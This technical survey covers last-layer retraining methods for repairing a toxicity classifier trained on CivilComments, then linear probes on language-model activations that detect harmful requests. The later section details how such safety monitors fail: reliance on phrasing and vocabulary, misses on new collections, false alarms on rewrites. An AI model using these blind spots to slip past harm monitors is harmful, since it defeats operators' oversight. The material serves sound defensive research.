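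If the classifier flags harmless comments that mention Muslims, a platform may delete what Muslims write about their own lives. If it misses toxic comments about Muslims, the abuse stays up. Worst-group accuracy counts these errors equally, though one may matter more to a platform than the other. A platform that sends flagged comments to human reviewers can tolerate more false alarms than one that deletes them automatically.

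The mention of an identity is a fairly weak cue for toxicity. Comments that mention one are toxic 16.4% of the time, and other comments 7.9% of the time. Because most comments in both groups are harmless, a classifier that used only this cue could be no more accurate than one that called every comment harmless, which would be right 88.7% of the time.

### A better worst group, but still a poor one

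Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia, and then applied DFR. They scored it on sixteen groups, the toxic and the harmless comments about each of eight identities. These groups overlap, since a comment can mention both women and Muslims. For the balanced set, they assigned each comment to the smallest group that contained it.

| Method | Worst group | Mean |
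|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| DFR on validation comments | 70.1% | 87.2% |
| DFR on reused training comments | 58.0% | 92.0% |
| Group DRO | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| Ordinary training without minority groups | 8.4% | 73.8% |
| DFR after training without minority groups | 66.5% | 85.9% |

DFR matches group DRO, but a worst-group accuracy of 70% is still too low to delete comments without human review. In at least one group, the classifier gets three comments in ten wrong, compared with five in ten for guessing.

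The drop in mean accuracy is also larger than it looks. Errors rise from 79 to 128 per 1,000 comments. Only about 113 of every 1,000 comments are toxic, so labeling them all harmless would give a higher mean accuracy than the repaired classifier has. Suppose, for illustration, that the original classifier catches 60% of toxic comments and the repaired one catches 80%. Per 1,000 comments, the original would flag 68 toxic and 34 harmless ones. The repaired one would flag 90 toxic and 105 harmless ones, so more than half of the comments it flagged would be harmless.

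Reusing training comments raises accuracy on the worst group by only 2.4 points. As with CelebA, a last layer fitted to examples the network has already trained on doesn't generalize well to new ones.

The last two rows of the table are the best evidence that the network represents toxicity but gives it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues trained BERT only on toxic comments that mention an identity and harmless comments that don't, so the cue predicted the label perfectly. The classifier got only 8.4% of its worst group right. Fitting a new last layer to training comments that included the missing groups raised this to 66.5%, within four points of the best result. BERT's pretraining may explain part of this result, as ImageNet pretraining did on Waterbirds, but Kirichenko and colleagues tested pretrained features alone only on the two image datasets.

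### Balancing only the classes

DFR needs identity labels on the comments used for retraining. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) asked how much of DFR's benefit remains without those labels. In class-balanced retraining, they fit the new last layer to held-out data in which each class is equally common, without balancing the data by cue. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

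| Held-out data for the new last layer | CivilComments | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 57.6% | 41.9% | 64.6% |
| Equal classes | 80.4% | 73.7% | 64.7% |
| Equal groups (DFR) | 81.8% | 87.0% | 70.8% |

These CivilComments figures are not comparable with the 70.1% above, because LaBonte and colleagues pool the eight identities and score four groups. Pooling hides the identity on which the classifier does worst. (They write that Kirichenko and colleagues scored four groups too, but Kirichenko and colleagues describe sixteen.)

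On CivilComments, equal classes account for almost 23 of the 24 points that DFR gains over retraining in natural proportions. Bayes' rule suggests why. The log-odds that a comment $x$ is toxic are

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{toxic}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{harmless})} + \ln\frac{P(x\mid\text{toxic})}{P(x\mid\text{harmless})}$$

The first term on the right depends only on how common toxic comments are. In the training set, harmless comments outnumber them 7.8 to one, so the term is −2.06. Making the classes equal in size raises it to zero but doesn't change the second term, which holds all the evidence from the comment itself. A logistic regression that fits the data well would therefore keep the same weights, including the weight on the identity cue, and add 2.06 to every score. It would then call a comment toxic on less evidence.

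The results in the table fit the relative sizes of the class imbalance and the spurious cue in each dataset. Non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones 7.8 to one, while mentioning an identity multiplies the odds of toxicity by only 2.3. In CelebA, dark-haired people outnumber blond ones by only 5.7 to one, while the odds of being blond are 15 times higher for women than for men. Balancing the classes in CelebA therefore leaves most of the cue in place, and DFR does much better than class balancing. In MultiNLI the classes are already equal, so class balancing changes nothing.

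LaBonte and colleagues find that the ordinary classifier does worst on toxic comments that mention an identity, which supports the same conclusion. The cue favors the correct label for these comments, so relying on it can't cause the errors. A general bias toward the non-toxic label explains them better, and insults about identity may also be harder to recognize.

To measure how much of the repair comes from a lower threshold, researchers could keep the original last layer, lower the score at which it calls a comment toxic until it flags as many comments as the repaired classifier, and compare the two classifiers on their worst groups. If the results match, CivilComments shows little about underweighted features in ordinary training. But a lower threshold can't explain the recovery from 8.4%, because that classifier had learned to associate identities with toxicity. A threshold low enough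 to catch toxic comments that mention no identity would flag even more of the harmless comments that mention one.

### Choosing which comments to label

Class-balanced retraining still needs a toxicity label on every held-out comment. LaBonte and colleagues try to use far fewer labels with selective last-layer finetuning (SELF). The version they recommend has four steps.

1. Train the network in the ordinary way, and save a copy from early in training.
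2. Run both copies on unlabeled held-out comments and measure how much their predictions differ.
3. Ask people to label the $n$ comments with the largest differences.
4. Starting from the existing last layer, continue training that layer on these comments, with the classes balanced.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much the final network and the early copy differ on a comment. If the final network gives a comment a 90% chance of being toxic and the early copy gives it 50%, the divergence is $0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.37$. If the early copy gives it 85%, the divergence is only 0.01. The idea is that a network learns simple patterns first, so the two should differ most on comments that break those patterns.

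On CivilComments, SELF reached 79.1%, close to DFR's 81.8%. But choosing the same kind of small set at random gave 80.5%, so selecting examples by disagreement had no measurable benefit here. That would be expected if most of the improvement comes from class balance. On CelebA and MultiNLI, where the cue matters more, selection by disagreement beat random selection by 3.7 and 5.7 points, though the random results varied a lot between runs.

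Choosing the comments that the network gets most wrong was much worse, at 62.7%. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that this selects the hardest or noisiest examples, whereas choosing by disagreement selects the most uncertain ones. In toxicity data, the original annotators may have mislabeled some of the comments with the largest errors. LaBonte and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell during ordinary training, which undermines methods that depend on an early copy of the network relying on the cue more than the final network does.

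### Weighting comments by the network's errors

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) comes from Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, a different team from the one that ran the parity experiments. They train a network on 80% of the training data and use the other 20% to refit the last layer, with more weight on examples that the network handles badly. The weight of example $i$ is

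$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}}$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the original network gives to the correct label, and $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of examples with that label. The setting $\gamma$ controls how strongly errors count. The denominator makes the weights add up to one.

Take 1,000 held-out comments, of which 887 are harmless and 113 toxic, and let $\gamma$ be 4.

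| | Harmless comment, correct label given 95% | Toxic comment, correct label given 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 1/887 = 0.00113 | 1/113 = 0.00885 |
| $e^{-4\hat p}$ | 0.0224 | 0.301 |
| Weight before dividing by the sum | 0.0000252 | 0.00267 |

The toxic comment gets 106 times as much weight as the harmless one. A factor of 7.8 comes from its class being rarer, and a factor of 13.5 comes from the network's error. If $\gamma$ is zero, only the class factor remains, and the method becomes class-balanced retraining.

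The new last layer minimizes the weighted loss plus a penalty for moving away from the old one:

$$\sum_i \mu_i\, \ell_i(\phi) + \lambda \lVert \phi - \hat\phi \rVert^2$$

where $\ell_i$ is the usual loss on example $i$, $\phi$ is the new layer's weights and $\hat\phi$ the old ones. The penalty, whose strength is $\lambda$, keeps the new layer from fitting the heavily weighted examples at the expense of all the others.

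Like choosing comments by their errors, AFR can give too much weight to mislabeled comments. Suppose an annotator marked a toxic comment as harmless and the network correctly gives "harmless" a probability of only 2%. AFR then gives this comment about 41 times the weight of the well-classified harmless comment in the table. A moderate $\gamma$ and the penalty limit the damage.

On CivilComments, Qiu and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 57.4% to 68.7%, while mean accuracy fell from 92.6% to 89.8%. They appear to have used the unpooled groups. If so, their worst-group accuracy is 1.4 points lower than DFR's on the same groups, and their mean accuracy is 2.6 points higher. They also used no identity labels in the retraining data, and a platform might well prefer their method to DFR. Just Train Twice, an older method that trains a second full network with extra weight on the first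 one's mistakes, does slightly better on both measures (69.3% worst-group and 91.1% mean) but takes much longer to train.

### Where the gains come from

LaBonte and colleagues had also reported an improvement that seemed to need no extra data. They set aside 5% of the training data, trained on the rest, and then refitted the last layer on the 5% with balanced classes. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17 points higher than with class-balanced training on all the data, even though both parts had the same imbalance between groups.

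Hill and colleagues first suspected that the network represents seen and unseen data differently. Late in training, a network can map all its training examples from one class to nearly the same representation, an effect called neural collapse. Majority groups would dominate the class's average representation, so the last layer would suit them. New examples don't collapse, so a last layer fitted to them might approach the maximum-margin classifier, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Theory links this classifier to good worst-group accuracy under some conditions.

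Their measurements did not support this explanation. Under neural collapse, the scatter of representations within each class goes to zero relative to the distance between class averages. On all four datasets this ratio leveled off well above zero, even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and it was similar for training and held-out data. The last layer was still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. On CivilComments, the correlation between a group's smallest margin and its test accuracy was between −0.14 and 0.06, though this is based on only three runs.

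Group balance explained the results much better. In the experiments described earlier, where they varied the ratio of minority to majority examples, a new last layer fitted at a given ratio had nearly the same worst-group accuracy as a whole network trained at that ratio. On CivilComments, the correlations between the two accuracies were between 0.995 and 0.999. Each correlation comes from only five ratios, and any two curves that rise together will correlate strongly, so the closeness of the curves is better evidence than the coefficients. When Hill and colleagues refitted the last layer to data as unbalanced as the training set, without balancing the classes, worst-group accuracy fell or stayed within the variation between runs on all four datasets.

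They attribute the free lunch partly to a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes in ordinary training by drawing rare-class examples more often, which can badly hurt performance when the whole network is trained on CelebA or CivilComments. Refitting only the last layer avoids this problem because the representation doesn't change. That is a practical advantage, even if refitting has no special ability to find unbiased weights.

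### The best weights

Weighting every group equally is a sensible default, but it doesn't always give the best worst-group accuracy. It minimizes the average loss over the groups, whereas worst-group accuracy depends only on the group with the highest error rate. If a balanced classifier gets 10% of harmless comments and 30% of toxic ones wrong, giving toxic comments more weight could bring both error rates close to 20%. Average accuracy over the groups would barely change, but worst-group accuracy would rise by about ten points.

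Hill and colleagues cite 2025 work by Qiao, Wu and colleagues on weighting examples to improve performance on the worst group. Equal groups often come close to the best result, but on MultiNLI the best weights favor the majority groups. This explains the drop Hill and colleagues saw on MultiNLI as they approached equal groups.

Any weighting is limited in what it can do without group labels. Qiu and colleagues trained a small neural network to find weights that would balance the groups, using only the original classifier's predictions and the correct labels. It failed on CelebA. The weights it learned were close to the exponential curve in the AFR formula, so a different formula would probably not help much. With true group labels, a new last layer trained on the same data could reach 86% on CelebA, compared with 82% for AFR, so the labels are worth roughly four percentage points there.

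### What the repair costs

Computation is the smallest requirement. Once the representations are saved, Qiu and colleagues can refit the last layer in less than a minute. On average across five datasets, AFR took 6% longer than ordinary training, while Just Train Twice took 205% longer.

Labels cost more, and the methods differ widely in what they need on CivilComments:

| Method | Toxicity labels beyond the training set | Identity labels for fitting |
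|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | none | 269,038 comments |
| DFR | 45,180 comments | 45,180 comments |
| Class-balanced retraining | about 22,600 comments | none |
| SELF | fewer than about 680 comments | none |
| AFR | none | none |

The counts for DFR and class-balanced retraining are the sizes of the full held-out sets the researchers used, but both methods can work with smaller sets. LaBonte and colleagues say that class-balanced retraining needs no group labels. Group DRO, SELF and AFR also need some group labels for choosing their settings, but a small number can be enough. On Waterbirds, AFR got nearly its full benefit from five labeled pictures, while DFR overfitted to the same five and did worse than ordinary training. With plenty of group labels, DFR did better than AFR on CelebA.

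The repaired classifier's extra mistakes can easily outweigh all of these costs. At a million comments a day, DFR's loss of 4.9 points in mean accuracy means 49,000 more mistakes daily. Hill and colleagues report that a new last layer usually leaves average accuracy about the same, but in their main experiment the classes were already balanced in both stages of training. A platform that moves from natural proportions to balanced classes should expect a drop closer to the one Kirichenko and colleagues measured.

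### When a safety classifier is a good candidate

Someone has to know the cue or infer it. AFR and SELF infer it from errors and disagreements, which works when the errors fall mainly in the neglected groups. On CelebA this was only partly true, and on CivilComments choosing examples at random worked just as well. Checking which groups have the errors before choosing a method is useful because the obvious cue may not be the main problem.

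Examples that break the pattern must also exist. CivilComments has over 90,000 harmless comments that mention an identity. To repair a filter that blocks every request mentioning a weapon, a company would need harmless requests that mention weapons, perhaps from novelists or historians. It may not need many. LaBonte and colleagues started from a balanced set and replaced examples from the worst group with others from the same class. With a quarter of the original worst-group examples left, retraining gave 67% of the gain, averaged over four datasets. On CelebA, that quarter was 23 photographs of blond men.

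The core feature must be decodable, and fitting a last layer to a balanced set is the test that takes the least compute. On CivilComments the results are only moderately encouraging. DFR, AFR, group DRO and Just Train Twice all reach between 68% and 71% accuracy on the worst group, even though group DRO and Just Train Twice train the whole network and give more weight to the examples it handles worst. All four may be limited by what BERT can represent or by how consistently people label toxicity. Park and colleagues report 74% for SCER, which suggests that some improvement is still possible. Having several people relabel a sample of the remaining errors would show how many are the model's mistakes and how many are labeling mistakes.

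The loss in average accuracy must also be acceptable, and it can be far larger than on CivilComments. Qiu and colleagues also tested pneumonia classification on chest X-rays from two collections, with the collection as the spurious cue. Ordinary training reached a mean accuracy of 95.3% but only 4.4% on the worst group. DFR raised worst-group accuracy to 59.8% but lowered mean accuracy to 64.2%. Neither classifier would be good enough for a hospital to use, and the result suggests that the features themselves are inadequate.

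### Several cues, and cues that change

Each of the eight identities in CivilComments is a separate cue, and a comment can mention several. Combining them in every possible way with the two labels would give 512 groups, most of them tiny or empty, so Kirichenko and colleagues used sixteen overlapping groups. This keeps the balanced set usable but ignores combinations of identities. A classifier could do well on comments about women and on comments about Muslims but still do badly on comments about Muslim women.

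More groups also make worst-group accuracy harder to measure. With 100 comments in a group and a true accuracy of 70%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 4.6 points, and the lowest of sixteen such measurements will tend to underestimate the true worst-group accuracy. Qiu and colleagues call this a limitation of AFR, because choosing its settings requires more group labels as the number of groups grows.

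A balanced set removes only the cues that someone thought to balance. Suppose a news event makes a new nickname common in abusive comments after the classifier is in use. The old balanced set would not limit the nickname's weight, and refitting to recent comments in their natural proportions would probably increase it, because the nickname does predict toxicity in those comments. To balance the nickname, the platform would have to find harmless comments that contain it. Retraining the last layer takes so little compute that the platform could practically repeat the repair every month, and SELF could pick comments to label from the unlabeled stream. The satellite image results give some reason to expect that a last layer fitted to recent data can adapt to change. The CivilComments results all use one fixed split of the data, so they don't show how quickly a repaired moderation classifier would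 go out of date.

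## Harmful requests to language models: probes that learn the form of a prompt

A company that runs a chatbot may want to detect harmful requests before the model answers them. It could send every request to a separate classifier, but the chatbot's model already computes a representation of each request, so a linear probe on that representation requires almost no extra computation. Earlier studies reported that such probes separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that these probes mostly learn how harmful prompts are phrased. Their experiments support this for the probes they trained. Evidence from other researchers suggests that the models still represent harmfulness itself.

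### Accurate only on familiar collections

Wang and colleagues tested seven open models from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. A language model reads a prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer. The researchers trained a support vector machine, a common maximum-margin classifier, on the last token's vector at the last layer for each prompt. Each training set combined up to 500 prompts from one harmless collection with up to 500 from one harmful collection.

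When the test prompts came from the same two collections, accuracy was above 98%. To test the probes on new collections, the researchers trained them on harmless instructions from the Alpaca collection and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models.

| Test prompts | Right answer | Trained with BeaverTailsEval | Trained with ForbiddenQuestions |
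|---|---|---|---|
| Same collections as in training | both kinds | 99.2–100% | 98.8–99.4% |
| Dolly | harmless | 79.2–87.6% | 89.0–95.2% |
| HarmBench | harmful | 10.5–30.5% | 0.0–7.5% |
| AdvBench | harmful | 12.1–43.4% | 0.4–15.2% |

Probes on the larger models, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, missed more of the harmful prompts than probes on the small versions.

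Each of the three new collections contains only one kind of prompt, which makes these numbers hard to interpret. Suppose a probe gives harmful training prompts a score of about +3 and harmless ones about −3, with the threshold at zero. If new phrasing lowers every score by 4, the harmful prompts score about −1 and the harmless ones about −7. The probe then misses every harmful prompt, even though a threshold of −4 would still separate the two kinds. The AUC would not change, because it depends only on how the probe ranks prompts. Wang and colleagues report accuracy but not AUC.

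The reported results rule out a uniform shift in scores as the whole explanation. If harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones, the probe would flag at least as large a share of HarmBench as of Dolly at any threshold. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, it flagged a smaller share. On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10% of Dolly and none of HarmBench. A lower threshold might recover much of that probe's performance, because its AUC on those two collections could be as high as 0.90.

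The cause may simply be grammar. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that only distinguished questions from instructions would do well in training, miss nearly all of HarmBench and AdvBench, and flag some of the harmless questions in Dolly. The table shows roughly this pattern, though Wang and colleagues did not test the explanation.

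### Word counts, rewrites and paraphrases

To find out how much of the task requires understanding a prompt, Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier on counts of words and short phrases. It treats each word or phrase as independent evidence and adds up the log-odds, as the swan classifier does, but with thousands of entries instead of two. Its accuracy on test prompts from the same collections as the training prompts ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%.

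This means word choice alone nearly separates the collections, so high accuracy on them is poor evidence that a probe has found harmfulness. But the probe doesn't necessarily rely on words, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways. A probe on the first layer, before the model has done most of its processing, also scored 94% to 98%, which is further evidence that the task is easy.

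For the next test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless ones while preserving each prompt's grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o rephrase these rewrites. The table shows accuracy for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless collection.

| Model | Harmful collection | Original prompts | Harmless rewrites | Rewrites after paraphrasing |
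|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

Every rewrite is harmless, so an accuracy of 24% means that the probe flagged 76% of them as harmful. Accuracy on the rewrites ranged from 8% to 37% across all the combinations tested. The caption of the results table mistakenly describes this as high accuracy, but the numbers and the main text both show that the probes failed.

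The probes' training data contained no harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones, so phrasing predicted the label as well as harm did. In the stacked images, a cue that always predicted the label could also keep a network from learning the core feature. That can't have happened here, because the language model learned its features before the probes were trained, and training the probes didn't change them. The language model's features are more like the ImageNet features used on Waterbirds, which may contain the core feature whatever the new dataset looks like.

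The rewrites probably exaggerate how often such a probe would flag real users. GPT-4o was instructed to choose words that looked or sounded similar, and one example in its instructions turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes", which few people would type. XSTest is more realistic because its harmless prompts use alarming words in natural questions, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts, so they respond to vocabulary as well as phrasing.

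Accuracy recovered after paraphrasing, which suggests that the phrasing of the rewrites had caused many of the false alarms. But the paraphrases are all harmless too, so a probe that classified every unfamiliar prompt as harmless would score 100%. A complete test would vary the phrasing of harmful and harmless prompts and measure both false alarms and misses.

Changing the type of probe made little difference. On one Gemma model, logistic regression and a small neural network scored 99% on familiar prompts but only about 23% to 30% on the rewrites. A more flexible classifier doesn't help when the harmful prompts in the training data are also consistently phrased differently from the harmless ones.

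### Does the model represent harm before anyone asks?

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models whether each prompt was harmful, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer. The models were right on 99.8% to 100% of the prompts from Alpaca and Dolly and on 96.5% to 99.8% of those from AdvBench and HarmBench. The researchers conclude that language models understand harmfulness but that the probes do not use this understanding.

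Another explanation is that a model computes whether a prompt is harmful only when asked. The representation of the plain prompt might then contain no information about harmfulness, and better training data would not help a probe find it. If the model already represents harmfulness while processing the prompt, a probe trained on better data should work.

Wang and colleagues don't settle this, because they asked the models only about ordinary collections, not about the rewrites or XSTest, where form is not a reliable sign of harm. Still, the models, unlike the probes, answered without training on a particular pair of collections, so they could not have learned the accidental differences between the two.

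They also plotted the representations using principal component analysis, and the harmful prompts fell into the same clusters as their harmless rewrites. These plots show only the directions along which the representations vary most. Phrasing may account for most of that variation, while harmfulness may lie along a direction with less variation, where a linear classifier could still find it.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They studied two Llama models and a Qwen model at two positions in the input, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the fixed markers that follow it. For each layer, they computed one average representation for harmful prompts that the model refused and another for harmless prompts that it accepted. They then checked which average was closer to the representations of prompts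 the model had handled wrongly.

Harmless prompts that the model had refused were mostly closer to the harmless average at the end of the request, but were closer to the refused average after the markers. The model apparently represents harmfulness at the first position and its coming refusal at the second, and the two don't always match. A probe's result may therefore depend on which token it reads.

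Zhao and colleagues turned this into a detector with almost nothing to train. It computes

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h_l, \mu_l^{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h_l, \mu_l^{\text{harmless}})\right]$$

where $h_l$ is the representation at the end of the request in layer $l$, $L$ is the number of layers, and the two $\mu_l$ are the average representations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A positive result means "harmful".

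Zhao and colleagues tested their detector on XSTest prompts that each model had wrongly refused. It correctly classified 100%, 78.5% and 91.6% of them as harmless for the three models. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe prompts, was correct on 84.4%, 50.0% and 50.0%. The detector's false alarm rate was thus between 0% and 21.5%, compared with 40% to 80% for Wang and colleagues' probes on harmless XSTest prompts. The models and the exact prompts differ, but alarming words evidently don't have to mislead every method that reads a model's representation.

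The detector was less reliable on harmful prompts that the models had wrongly accepted. It caught 93.9% of them in one model but only 59.3% and 54.6% in the other two. These prompts came from a different collection than the harmless ones, so differences in phrasing could still have contributed to the result.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the models use the information that the detector relies on. They appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The models normally answered "No" for harmless requests. When the researchers added the difference between the harmful and harmless averages to the models' internal vectors, the answer often changed to "Certainly". Adding the corresponding difference for refusal mostly left the answer at "No". The researchers had computed the harmfulness difference from requests without the appended question, so its effect is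 hard to explain if the models start to represent harm only when asked about it.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, supports the same conclusion. They used about 70,000 synthetic prompts to train probes to detect requests for information about biological weapons. One probe read the model's representation after an added question that asked whether the request was harmful. Another scored every token of the plain request, smoothed the scores with a moving average and took the highest. The two performed about equally well. If the model represented harmfulness only when asked about it, the first probe should have been clearly better.

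The comparison is imperfect because the two probes also combine tokens differently. The topic is narrow, too, and a probe may perform fairly well by detecting that a request is about dangerous biology. But together with the results of Zhao and colleagues, the comparison makes poor training data the more likely cause of the failures that Wang and colleagues found.

### Separating form from harm

The deciding experiment would train the probe on harmful and harmless prompts with the same grammar, the same alarming words and the same range of styles, so that only the meaning predicts the label. The researchers would then test the probe on collections written by other people, each containing both kinds of prompt. If the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, the representation must contain something close to harmfulness. If it failed, they could repeat the test with the question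 about harm added, to see whether the model represents harmfulness only when the prompt includes that question.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes probes trained on all of XSTest, where alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless prompts. The probes clearly outperformed a classifier based only on the words, so they must have used information in the representation beyond vocabulary.

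The second half of the test used OR-Bench, whose prompts were written by a different method. Both the probes and the word classifier were less accurate there, and the probes lost more accuracy. At their default threshold, probes on four models flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The probes still distinguished toxic from harmless prompts, but far too poorly to block requests on their own.

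The threshold problem appears here too. A threshold chosen to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because those prompts generally received lower scores. Someone who saw only the OR-Bench figures might have concluded that the probes had learned almost nothing.

The same probes flagged more harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts when applied to distilled models, which had learned from another model's outputs. The share flagged rose to between 38% and 68%. An operator who updates a model should therefore recheck both the probe and its threshold.

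XSTest balances vocabulary but not every aspect of form, and any single collection has cues of its own. The results are what we would expect if the representation contains information about harmfulness and the probe also learned cues specific to XSTest. Training on several balanced collections and holding out a different one each time would show how much of the remaining error comes from such cues.

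### Training data that makes words less useful

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tried to keep such cues out of the training data. Their probes detect conversations in which a model's response could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. When they first had GPT-4o write examples of high and low stakes, it conveyed the difference largely through particular words, so they changed the procedure.

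1. GPT-4o invented a varied set of situations with high or low stakes.
2. For each situation, it wrote requests in different tones, lengths, languages and styles.
3. It rated the stakes of each request and its own confidence, and the researchers discarded ambiguous or uncertain cases.
4. They trained a classifier on word counts and removed examples dominated by telltale words such as "minor" or "trivial".

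McKenzie and colleagues trained all their probes on vectors from the 31st of 80 layers in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They found a mean AUC above 0.91 on six collections that differed from the training data. Each test set contained equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples, which avoids the problem with one-class tests. The results are much better than those of Wang and colleagues, although stakes may be easier to detect than harm. GPT-4o supplied the labels for both training and testing, and McKenzie and colleagues mostly agreed with the samples they checked by hand.

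The probe still depended somewhat on individual words. It gave a high-stakes score to a question about picking up a food delivery through emergency exit doors. When the researchers deleted the word "emergency", the score changed to low stakes.

A probe can have a good AUC and still be too inaccurate to use alone. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model given the same task. If 1,000 of every million conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 430 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only 4% of its alarms would be right. That is acceptable if an alarm sends the conversation to a more careful check, but not if it blocks the user.

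Labeled examples from the setting where the probe will run help a good deal. Adding only 32 from the new collections improved the probe's performance, and with more it outperformed the best prompted language model. As with toxic comments, most of the effort goes into finding and labeling suitable examples rather than fitting the weights.

### Probes in use at Google and Anthropic

Google has used probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models since at least early 2026. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which concerns requests for help with cyberattacks. A prompt's form is an especially poor guide to harm here because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. The researchers therefore trained their probes on "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks, typically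 questions about how a well-known breach happened. Security experts collected and labeled the short hard negatives.

In the table, two Gemini models are prompted to classify each request, and the probes classify it using the internal vectors of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Classifier | Ordinary requests flagged | Hard negatives flagged | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, very long prompts |
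|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, when asked | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% |

On short attacks, the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share, but the probe flagged fewer than half as many hard negatives. So in this domain, a probe can classify a plain request better than the model does when asked to. The comparison also shows that probes trained with hard negatives need not rely on surface form more than a full language model does. It can't show how much the hard negatives contributed, because Kramár and colleagues trained all of these probes with them.

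The difference between the probes in the last column has nothing to do with spurious cues. A simple linear probe averages its scores over every token, so a short harmful passage has almost no effect on the average of a prompt with hundreds of thousands of tokens. The selected probe scores each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest result:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

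Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is a learned weight for how much that token matters. The probe combines ten sets of these weights and scores. It can be trained without very long prompts, which would have made training 22 times as expensive. A probe can thus fail to generalize because of how it combines tokens, even when the underlying feature is present and the labels are sound.

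The selected probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. When Kramár and colleagues sent only the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars overlapped. Their weighting counts a false alarm on an ordinary request 25 times as heavily as one on a hard negative. A company with many users who are security professionals might choose different weights.

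In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a linear probe on the vectors from all layers of a Claude model to detect requests and answers related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The labels applied to whole conversations, but the probe had to score each conversation as it unfolded. With an ordinary loss, a harmless opening that sometimes leads to harm would get an ambiguous score. They therefore averaged scores over 16 tokens and gave most weight in training to the places where the probe's harm scores were highest. This lets the probe give the opening a low score and the harmful part a high score later. It also heavily penalizes a high score anywhere in a harmless conversation.

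The probe caught harmful conversations nearly as well as a separate classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which suggests it still gave some weight to scientific subject matter. The mistakes of the probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, so combining the probe with a classifier was useful.

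In the final system, the probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to the separate classifier, and the two scores together determine the outcome. In a month-long trial, the probe passed on about 5.5% of real traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 cases the probe flagged. A probe with some spurious weights can still be useful when a false alarm leads only to a second check.

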